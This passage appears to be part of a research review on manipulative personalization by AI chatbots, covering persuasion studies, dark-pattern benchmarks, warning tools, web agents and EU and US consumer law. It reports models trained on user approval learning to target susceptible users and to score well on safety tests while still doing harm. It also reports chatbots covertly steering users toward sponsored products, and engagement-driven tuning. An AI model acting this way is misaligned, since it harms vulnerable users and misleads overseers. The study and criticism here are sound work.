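Until recently, a person had to write each version of a message, which limited how finely a company could tailor its advertising. Matz and colleagues describe a fully automated process that would profile customers, write an ad for each one and adjust it to their reactions. They expect it to cost almost nothing to run once it is built.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, over five times the average gain from personalization. With this method, a small model that fits on a laptop became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by about two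 points, although nobody had asked for false ones. Models that large companies had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points.

#### How training on approval can single people out

This kind of learning can also produce tailoring that nobody designed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model.

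In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most gave a thumbs up to sound advice, but a small minority, as few as 2 percent in some runs, were easily led and approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model could therefore win more approval by treating the two groups differently than by responding to everyone the same way. It learned to identify the susceptible users from clues in the text about each user, and it encouraged them while giving the others sound advice.

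The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The model often scored no worse than before the training on ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language.

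This result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. The susceptible users were simulated, and their descriptions hinted fairly plainly that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people are harder to read, but the model was small even for 2024, and a more capable one should be better at picking up faint clues.

#### What companies have done since

Training on real users' reactions is now established practice. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers retrain models on successive batches of feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

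*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with higher engagement as a stated goal. Meta selected training examples partly by the predicted chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest rise was 19.4 percent in engagement depth, a measure of how much people used the product if they used it at all.

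This does not show that Meta's models singled out vulnerable people. The company relied mainly on trained reviewers to judge which replies were better, and it screened conversations and models for safety. But its main measures of the models' replies covered traits such as length, emojis, preachiness and unnecessary refusals, not guilt or pressure. A signal that records only whether someone continued the conversation would also count a second goodbye as a success.

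So the third premise has the best support of the five. It also makes the second less important, because a system that learns from millions of results can detect when tailoring works and for whom.

### Messages that nobody else sees

Rivals, journalists and regulators can all read a misleading claim on a company's billboard, but only the user sees what a chatbot writes to them. Matz and colleagues expect that auditors will find it almost impossible to reconstruct what any one person saw.

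There is some evidence that chatbots already treat different kinds of people differently. Chu and colleagues grouped users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and found that GPT-4.1 asked higher-risk users fewer questions. Replika gave more advice to users who felt strongly attached to it. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Neither difference amounts to manipulation, but finding them required comparing conversations from different users.

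An auditor could also miss the users who are being manipulated. If a chatbot manipulates only 2 percent of users, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Test accounts with signs of debt, like those in the section on urgency, are much more likely to detect the manipulation, but only if the auditor has some idea of which weaknesses to look for.

The company can still see the pattern, because it has the logs and must record results if it wants to learn from them. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. Their participants also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary one. But users can't compare their conversations with a million others, as the company can.

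### Whether defences keep up

The fifth premise is the most speculative, because nobody has measured how fast defences are growing. Some of the obvious defences look weak. Matz and colleagues told some people that AI had written the ads they were about to see, and told others that it had also targeted the ads at particular personalities. Neither notice measurably changed how much people preferred the ads that matched their personalities. Knowing about AI may not help much either. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the assistant's advice, though they may have overrated themselves.

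Language models could lower the cost of other defences, as they do for manipulation. A model that can write a million offers can also play a thousand test customers, or check an offer for the person who receives it. Companies that manipulate customers may also lose them. People with the covert assistant used it as much as everyone else during the study, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The risk of losing customers is a weaker deterrent for a company that makes cancelling difficult.

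Individuals, however, have no more attention to spare than before. Late in the evening, Dana is reading for the first time a reply that the chatbot may have tried on a million people. The premise seems right about people who face such a system alone, but whether it holds for regulators and auditors depends on how much access and computing power they get.

### Which uses survive the argument

Many of the qualities that make personalization risky also make it helpful. Akbulut and colleagues mention benefits for teaching, access to technology and respect for differences in people's values. Matz and colleagues note that tailored messages can encourage people to save money or live more healthily. An app that treated everyone as an average customer could not have warned Dana that she was £80 short of her rent.

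*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but also warns that a system might gradually change what people want into something more profitable, and then appear to be doing what they asked. A company could then point to satisfied users as proof that it had served them well.

The five premises apply to a good tutor as much as to a pushy salesman. A maths tutor that knows a pupil's usual mistakes, costs almost nothing to run and learns which explanations work would be useful. The risk depends on how the system measures success. If the tutor is scored on whether the pupil can solve the next problem alone, each improvement helps the pupil, but if it is scored on minutes spent in the app, it may learn to hold back the answer.

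Many uses pass easily on this basis, such as explaining something at the right level, remembering an allergy or warning about a bill. A company may also choose which true reasons to mention. If Dana asks whether the app is worth keeping, the company can reasonably mention its overdraft alerts and leave out the features for landlords, because the alerts bear on her situation. Using her overdrafts to decide how frightening to make the message, or how little time to give her to answer, does not pass. Training on approval or time spent is harder to judge. It can improve a product, but a company that uses it should check how the model behaves with its most susceptible users, because average results won't show this.

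A public health campaign that writes one vaccination message for anxious people and another for sociable ones is a harder case. The campaign gains nothing for itself, but it still chooses words for their effect on a particular kind of person. It could tell people about the tailoring, and if the result from Matz and colleagues' ads also holds for health messages, it would lose little by doing so. A company that keeps its tailoring secret could then not claim that telling people would ruin the message.

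## Detecting the patterns: tests of models, users' own judgement and warnings

A tester could have found Claire's tricks before Dana opened the app. If no tester did, Dana has to notice them herself, late in the evening, unless another program warns her while she reads.

### Tests that score single replies

One way to test a model is to send it messages that invite manipulation and count how often it obliges. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, did this with 660 prompts in six categories:

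- Brand bias: the reply favours the developer's own company or products.
- User retention: it tries to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend.
- Sycophancy: it bends the truth to agree with what the user already believes.
- Anthropomorphization: it suggests that the chatbot is a person or has human feelings.
- Harmful generation: it contains harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime.
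- Sneaking: it changes the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarized or rephrased.

The researchers wrote some prompts for each category by hand, used language models to generate similar ones, and reviewed the results. They then ran every prompt once on fourteen models. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, checked the replies for the pattern each prompt tested. On average, the pattern appeared in 48 percent of replies, with rates from 13 percent for sycophancy to 79 percent for sneaking.

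The prompts were written to elicit bad behaviour, so the 48 percent figure doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The judges also weren't entirely neutral, since Google's was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's own models. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version of DarkBench, with ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, tested on nearly 40 models. One new category, asymmetry abuse, covers replies that exploit a lack of knowledge the user has admitted. Another, substantive evasion, covers replies that dodge a hard question while seeming to answer it. The other two new categories apply only to models that write out their reasoning, and cover reasoning that misleads the reader or makes an answer look more trustworthy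 than it is. Three judge models voted on each reply, and human experts checked a sample of about 23 percent.

The average rate was about 28 percent in Chinese and 29 percent in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on had the lowest rate, about 12 percent, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, about 44 percent. The rate for user retention was above 72 percent in both languages, while the rate for anthropomorphization was below 5 percent.

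The drop from 48 percent to 28 is not evidence that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges had all changed. Liu and colleagues also left out prompts that a model refused to answer on safety grounds, which can make a cautious model look worse. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and manipulates in 15 of the remaining 60, it scores 25 percent instead of 15.

Neither test fits the four patterns well:

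| Pattern | Nearest category | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake persona | Anthropomorphization | The persona that a company writes into the system prompt |
| Urgency aimed at an inferred vulnerability | Asymmetry abuse | Weaknesses that the user never mentioned, and false deadlines |
| Hidden decline controls | Substantive evasion | Buttons, menus and whether a cancellation goes through |
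| Repeated pressure after refusal | User retention | The refusal |

Anthropomorphization is the tested behaviour closest to fake personas, but its low rates may not hold for company chatbots. The models Diep tested disclosed that they were AI almost every time, but less often once they were given a professional role. Company chatbots usually have such a role, and Kran and colleagues say they could not systematically test products with private system prompts.

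Tests are worst at detecting repeated pressure, because a test with one prompt and one reply can't include a refusal and a second request. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their benchmark, DarkBench, don't cover nagging or confirm-shaming. A chatbot could get a perfect score in the user retention category by never pretending to be anyone's friend, and still make a customer three offers before cancelling her plan.

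### Manipulative wording and changed minds

Scores like these measure a model's propensity to manipulate, but not whether the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

In the public policy experiments, people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges and rated it again. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a made-up campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two made-up food supplements.

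The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting people to oppose the policy. For one group, its system prompt also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. For a second group, the prompt gave it the goal without mentioning those techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

Another model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the prompt included an instruction to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. At the 8.8 percent rate, about 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one technique if the techniques were scattered at random (1 − 0.912⁵). They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the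 true share lower.

Yet the group that got over three times as many manipulative replies did not change its mind significantly more often, or sign or donate more. Both chatbots had more effect than the cards on most measures. On the other subjects, however, asking for manipulation strengthened people's existing preferences more in finance and reversed more preferences in health. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the extra techniques caused those differences.

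People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those that maligned others or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and models may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make it look less effective than it is. But the farewell experiments, which assigned replies at random, also found that a needy plea kept people in the conversation for less time than a hint of "one more thing".

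Warning signs are therefore good evidence of attempted manipulation, and so of process harm, but their number doesn't measure the danger. A single false deadline may keep Dana paying when six clumsy appeals to guilt may move nobody. To assess outcome harm, an auditor has to measure what people do.

A low count doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because the model that wasn't told to manipulate was usually about as effective. Some of that effect was presumably ordinary persuasion, but the experiments can't show how much came from manipulation because they had no group whose chatbot argued honestly and stated its goal. People in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its chatbot only on Americans may learn little about how it affects customers elsewhere.

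### Whether shoppers notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the average share of their answers that were correct, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

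| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

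Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The often-quoted jump from 22.4 to 61.2 percent came mainly from the instruction to persuade rather than from the chat format, because a chatbot that only put the sponsored books first did not significantly outdo the search page.

The models rarely told outright lies about the books. They praised the sponsored ones warmly, but did so too often for the praise to explain which users chose them. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A reader would have trouble spotting this, since a dull description of a good book need not contain anything false.

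The persuasion seems to have done people little harm in this experiment, because the sponsored books were selected at random and so were on average as good as the others. People could also swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, though most people still kept it. The harm would be greater if a sponsor paid to promote an overpriced loan.

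#### What the labels did

The labels and the warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A modest benefit is still quite possible, because Salvi and colleagues had planned for only enough people to detect a difference of about 10 points. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart. Even so, more than half of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books chose one of them.

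Without labels, only 22.3 percent of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the model also had to hide its aim, the share fell to 14.6 percent. Those who noticed something could usually tell which books it was promoting, so most people's difficulty was becoming suspicious at all.

#### The same trick beside an honest reply

People seemed much better at spotting manipulation in the interviews that Shi and colleagues held with 34 adults aged 18 to 29. Each person read eleven pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and said whether either felt manipulative. In one pair, a user asked which colour of light would help them sleep, and the manipulative reply added a list of lamps to buy. Thirty-one of the 34 objected to it. Twenty-nine objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor, which suggests that people may recognise personas like Claire. But only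 17 objected to excessive flattery, and only 19 to an answer padded to prolong the conversation.

So about nine in ten spotted the lamps, compared with fewer than a quarter who noticed any bias in the bookshop. The setting probably explains much of the gap. The interviewers asked about manipulation directly and provided an honest version of the same reply for comparison, whereas a shopper expects recommendations and, like Dana, sees only one version. One woman found it "heart-warming" when a reply praised a user for giving up medication, but changed her mind after reading the neutral reply, which advised the user to speak to a doctor.

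People missed the subtler tricks for several reasons. Flattery and long answers seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. Some people cared only about whether the reply answered the question, and a few trusted the model more than their own judgement. The participants were young, regular chatbot users, many of them studying computing or design, so other groups might do worse.

Recognizing a trick didn't always make people dislike it. One man said that a flattering chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another participant wanted an exact, flattering guess at her IQ even though she didn't entirely believe it. Perhaps they endorsed the influence, as Dana did when she asked the app to delay her withdrawals. But they were judging a short exchange on a slide, and might feel differently after a year of flattery. Participants were less forgiving about money, and only one of the 31 people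 who recognized the trick in the list of lamps preferred that reply.

### A warning during the conversation

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested whether software could help users notice dark patterns. Their program reads a conversation as it happens and shows a cartoon dog beside it. When the program detects a dark pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected type and asks the user a question about the reply.

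In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a week in Paris with a chatbot, then used it to prepare a presentation about social media. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to use one of five DarkBench patterns, and each of those ten replies led to a choice. For example, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first was more expensive and had worse ratings. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative.

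The researchers divided people into five groups of 30 and recorded how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations:

| Help that people received | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

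Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected the written answers to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some other studies. Having to write may have annoyed people or used up the attention they needed, but the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so it is too early to say that writing made things worse.

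### Recognition and resistance

Across all five groups, 120 of the 150 people (80 percent) never flagged a manipulative reply. People who got dismissable warnings resisted more, but they didn't seem to recognize more of the manipulation. The warnings didn't raise the number of flags, and people who got them were no more likely to say afterwards that dark patterns had been present.

Part of this may be because people see little point in flagging a reply once the dog has barked at it, but that doesn't easily explain the answers they gave afterwards. Resisting manipulation may also take less insight than recognizing it. Someone choosing a hotel can resist a trick without identifying it if they hesitate long enough to look at the price and ratings, and a bark just before the choice may prompt them to do so.

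Better detection does not always change what people do. In the bookshop, labels and a warning raised the detection score from 17.9 to 35.1 percent but had little effect on what people chose. Among the Paris planners, those who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more replies but followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as everyone else.

It is therefore better for companies and regulators to test protections by measuring what people choose. In a survey that only asked people what they had noticed, the one warning that worked would have appeared ineffective. Similarly, people who take a course on naming dark patterns could get excellent exam results and still buy the same things.

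The chatbot's flattery was followed by the highest compliance of any pattern, at 77 percent, while people flagged only 4 percent of the flattering replies. But people may have accepted the suggestions that came with the compliments simply because they were good suggestions. To find out what the flattery added, the researchers would have to offer the same suggestions without it.

A warning that changes people's behaviour without their awareness is also a little uncomfortable. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that someone could misuse a similar tool to steer people. They want independent audits of the warning software, and they want it to run on the user's own device because it has to read every message. A company that ran it centrally would learn which users were easiest to influence.

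### False alarms and small groups

The warning system was often wrong. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted patterns per person and flagged about four of the other 18 replies. Some of those four may have contained unscripted manipulation, but when two of the researchers checked a sample, each found a dark pattern in only 2 percent of the replies that were meant to have none. So roughly a third of the warnings were probably mistakes.

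The share of warnings that are false would be much larger outside the laboratory, because manipulation would be rarer. Suppose that one reply in a hundred is manipulative and that the program makes errors at the same rates as in the laboratory. Among 1,000 replies, it would flag about nine of the ten manipulative ones and about 224 of the other 990. Only about 4 percent of its warnings would be correct, so most people would probably soon switch it off.

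The same arithmetic applies to the distress detector, but here false alarms do harm because users start to ignore a system that often gives wrong warnings. A useful program would need to raise far fewer false alarms, perhaps by warning users only when they are about to pay, share data or cancel.

False alarms make the result harder to interpret. The compliance figures cover only the manipulative recommendations, so they can't show whether people who got warnings also rejected good advice. A dog that barks at nearly half of a chatbot's replies might make users more reluctant to agree with the chatbot in general. Adding a comparison group whose dog barked at random would help separate better judgement from general suspicion.

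The groups were also small. Half of the people without help (15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent (four) of those with dismissable warnings. For the overall drop of 18 points, the spread of the results implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, so the warnings very probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The briefings may have helped too, since their results narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger study could settle the question. Nobody had to pay for the hotel or sleep in it, so people may also have been less careful than on a real trip.

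### Asking for a table

Users can protect themselves without recognizing a trick if they have a habit that works against tricks in general. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to the user's request in the sponsored-flight experiment. In the most effective addition, the user asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent on average in ten open models, and from 53 percent to zero in two OpenAI models.

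The title slightly overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to choose on price. Asking for the cheapest flight with a suitable schedule, without a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to 2.4 percent in the open models and 6.5 percent in the OpenAI ones. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less reliable, and in a few models it made almost no difference. A clear rule for choosing seems to work better than asking the model to act in the user's interest. It also worked better than changing the company's system prompt. When the researchers rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to put the customer first, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time, down from 45 percent.

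No people took part in this study, so it shows how models respond to the request but not how many users would remember to make it. Price is the right rule only if the options are otherwise similar, so someone choosing a therapist or a novel needs a better rule.

The researchers also describe a case that they expect neither the table request nor comparison websites to solve. When the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that someone in that position can't shop around. They didn't test the table request here, so it might have helped a little. But a table is useful only if it includes alternatives, and a lender has no reason to have its chatbot list a credit union. Dana has a similar problem, since a table of renewal offers won't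 include the option to cancel unless she asks for it.

### Sending an agent instead

Dana could also avoid the conversation by having a web-browsing AI agent cancel for her. One might expect the agent to ignore pressure, since it has no savings to feel ashamed of.

By contrast, Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns in web tasks they had generated steered agents 60 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. The agents completed almost every task on copies of the same pages without the dark patterns. Obstruction, which includes making a cancellation difficult, worked best, steering agents at least 86 percent of the time and people 44 percent. Sneaking, such as adding an unrequested item to the basket, was the only pattern on which any agent did slightly better than people.

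More capable models were often easier to steer. In one family of models, the rate at which they were steered rose from 38.5 percent for the smallest to 73.7 percent for the largest. This may be partly because weak agents fail before they reach the trick, since the smallest model completed only 12 percent of its tasks. But giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget had a similar effect. Asked to buy the best air fryer, it closed a pop-up that urged it to "secure" one model. With a small budget, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another fryer, but with a large one, it later recalled the pop-up as a possible clue to quality and bought the advertised model.

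Agents, too, can recognize a dark pattern and still fall for it. One was asked whether the user opposed *not* allowing the site to share personal information. In its reasoning, it called the question a deceptive double negative and correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" meant "allow", but it still answered yes. Warnings helped only in part. Describing dark patterns in GPT-4o's prompt lowered the rate at which it fell for them from 78.5 to 59.6 percent. A second model that pointed out the suspicious element on each page helped more, especially with false urgency, but much less when the agent had to take several extra steps to get around an obstacle.

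Guo and colleagues also tested five agents, on 313 tasks on live websites, and found that they behaved more like people, mostly falling for the same designs and avoiding the same ones. The two studies had different results for false signs of popularity, such as fake reviews. These steered Cuvin and colleagues' agents at least 60 percent of the time, while Guo and colleagues' agents mostly resisted them. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent told to buy "the best" product can treat popularity as evidence, while one told exactly what to buy can ignore it. All of these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

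Neither study tested nagging, the pattern for which Dana might most want an agent. Guo and colleagues excluded it because it has no fixed form on a page that they could insert and score. An agent wouldn't grow tired or worry about being rude, two reasons people give in to repeated requests. But it might well treat the offer of a free month as a way to save her money, and accept it unless she had told it to refuse every offer and bring back proof that the plan had ended.

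## What laws and developers' rules forbid

Several of the tricks Dana's chatbot uses are already illegal in both the European Union and the United States, mainly under consumer laws older than language models. Newer AI laws add less than one might expect, because they tend to apply only to serious harm or only to companion apps.

### What an authority has to prove

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, lists four conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a). A case has to meet all of them:

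1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. That reading fits the word "effect" in the third condition but is hard to reconcile with "purposefully" in the second. A company whose chatbot developed manipulative techniques through training would surely dispute it.

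Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists the covered vulnerabilities as age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where there is significant harm.

Consumer law sets a much lower bar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and an authority doesn't have to show that these have any effect. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would keep the old bans, add a ban on dark patterns and set new rules for addictive design. The European Parliament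 and the member states' governments can still change the proposal.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices in almost any business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires intent. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can under some narrower laws.

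### Rules on fake personas

Article 50 of the AI Act is the clearest rule against AI posing as a human. A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Proving a breach does not require proving harm. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law postponed other parts of the Act in July but did not change this date. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

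The company could probably satisfy Article 50 by putting "AI assistant" under Claire's name while still claiming she has eleven years of experience. The 2005 directive covers her false background, because it treats false claims about a trader's qualifications as misleading when they are likely to affect a customer's decision. Its blacklist also bans traders from posing as consumers, which covers a shop's invented buyers. That ban would not have covered the invented commenters in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, since the researchers weren't selling anything.

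American law treats an invented career much like any other false claim in an advert. The FTC has also banned fake reviews since 2024, including those written by AI. In California, a chatbot may not imply that it holds a healthcare licence, but this rule doesn't cover Claire because debt counselling isn't healthcare.

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's has applied since November 2025 and requires the chatbot to tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the user must also get a reminder every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

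Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so neither protects Dana. They also don't stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be lonely once it has given the notice, so a company could comply fully and still profit from a user who stays out of pity.

### Rules on urgency

The false midnight offer is probably the easiest of Dana's problems to take to a European regulator. The directive's blacklist bans falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to hurry the customer. The regulator would not have to show that the app knew about her debts or that she renewed.

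The law is less clear about a real deadline given only to people in debt. Under the directive, authorities must consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The company might reply that it knew nothing about Dana and that only its software had inferred her situation. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also partly covers this case. The Commission's guidelines on that ban count over-indebtedness as an economic situation but exclude loneliness, because anybody can be lonely. Exploiting a lonely person would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

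The Digital Fairness Act would extend the definition of a vulnerable consumer beyond age, disability and credulity to include any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she points out that tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to a sales pitch. Ordinary tiredness or loneliness may well not be grave enough to meet the new test.

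The proposal also has a loophole for companies that guess which customers are vulnerable. It would ban personalized prices that are likely to harm vulnerable people, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable. A company could profit from a distress detector that is wrong more often than right, like the one in the section on urgency, and truthfully say it wasn't certain that any particular customer was vulnerable. The limit has a good reason, since traders would otherwise have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. But a company that acts on its guess arguably shouldn't be excused because it was uncertain. According to the blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalized adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't include one.

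In the United States, a false deadline is deceptive whoever receives it. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it, which makes deception easier to prove if the targets are ill or very old. But a genuine two-hour offer to people in debt contains no false claim, so the FTC would have to challenge it as unfair. The company would reply that customers could avoid the injury by saying no.

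### Rules on hidden decline controls

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act almost certainly doesn't cover a private chat with a budgeting app, although its wording seems to fit Dana's two buttons. The article bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and one of its examples is making it harder to leave a service than to join. But it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread users' content to the public. It also excludes anything that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law already covers.

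That leaves the directive, which treats burdensome obstacles to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. A regulator would still have to argue that requiring a typed command is such an obstacle. The law is simpler for refusing to share data, because European data protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. That requirement is close to the symmetry test for decline controls, but it doesn't apply to subscriptions.

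The Digital Fairness Act would close most of these gaps. Its Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. The article includes a blacklist of ten dark patterns, which the Commission could later add to. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the list includes making refusal deliberately complicated. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article for a Czech business magazine, adds two more: presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The first would cover much of confirm-shaming, and the second describes Dana's screen rather well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that customers could also cancel online in a few clicks and would keep a right to reach a human.

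American rules on cancelling subscriptions are weaker than the FTC intended. In October 2024 the agency adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required cancelling a subscription to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The court did not find the requirement itself unlawful.

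The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still applies. It requires companies that charge customers repeatedly online to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The FTC can seek fines under the Act and used it in the Amazon case. The Act doesn't define "simple", so companies can argue that a cancellation process with extra screens still qualifies. But a company would find it hard to defend a chat that never shows the cancel command.

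Failing to tell customers about their rights is the hardest part of this pattern for the law to cover. The 2005 directive bans leaving out information that a customer needs for a decision, but a support chatbot's failure to mention a regulator may not affect a purchase. American deception law is also hard to apply, because a company generally has no duty to tell customers where they can complain about it.

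### Rules on repeated pressure

Repeated pressure escapes the law more easily than the other patterns because a second offer may be true. The Digital Services Act mentions repeated requests after a user has already chosen, but that provision applies only to platforms. The 2005 blacklist includes persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. It is unclear whether that covers a conversation the customer started, but notifications sent after the customer says goodbye fit it quite well.

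The proposed blacklist is more direct. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, which is close to what happened with Dana's free month. Sibony and colleagues point out another useful change, a clause confirming that *continuing to use a service* counts as a commercial decision. This is already the position in European guidance, but the clause would make it binding. Companies whose companion apps keep people talking would then find it harder to argue that consumer law doesn't apply because nobody bought anything.

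A separate article covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users switch them off. This probably wouldn't help someone whose AI companion responds to "goodnight" with pleas to stay, since few people will look for a setting at that moment.

If Dana sends an agent to cancel, the proposal would give her some control over how it responds to the offer of a free month. Dolejš explains that companies offering such agents would have to let users choose whether to approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, or leave everything to the agent.

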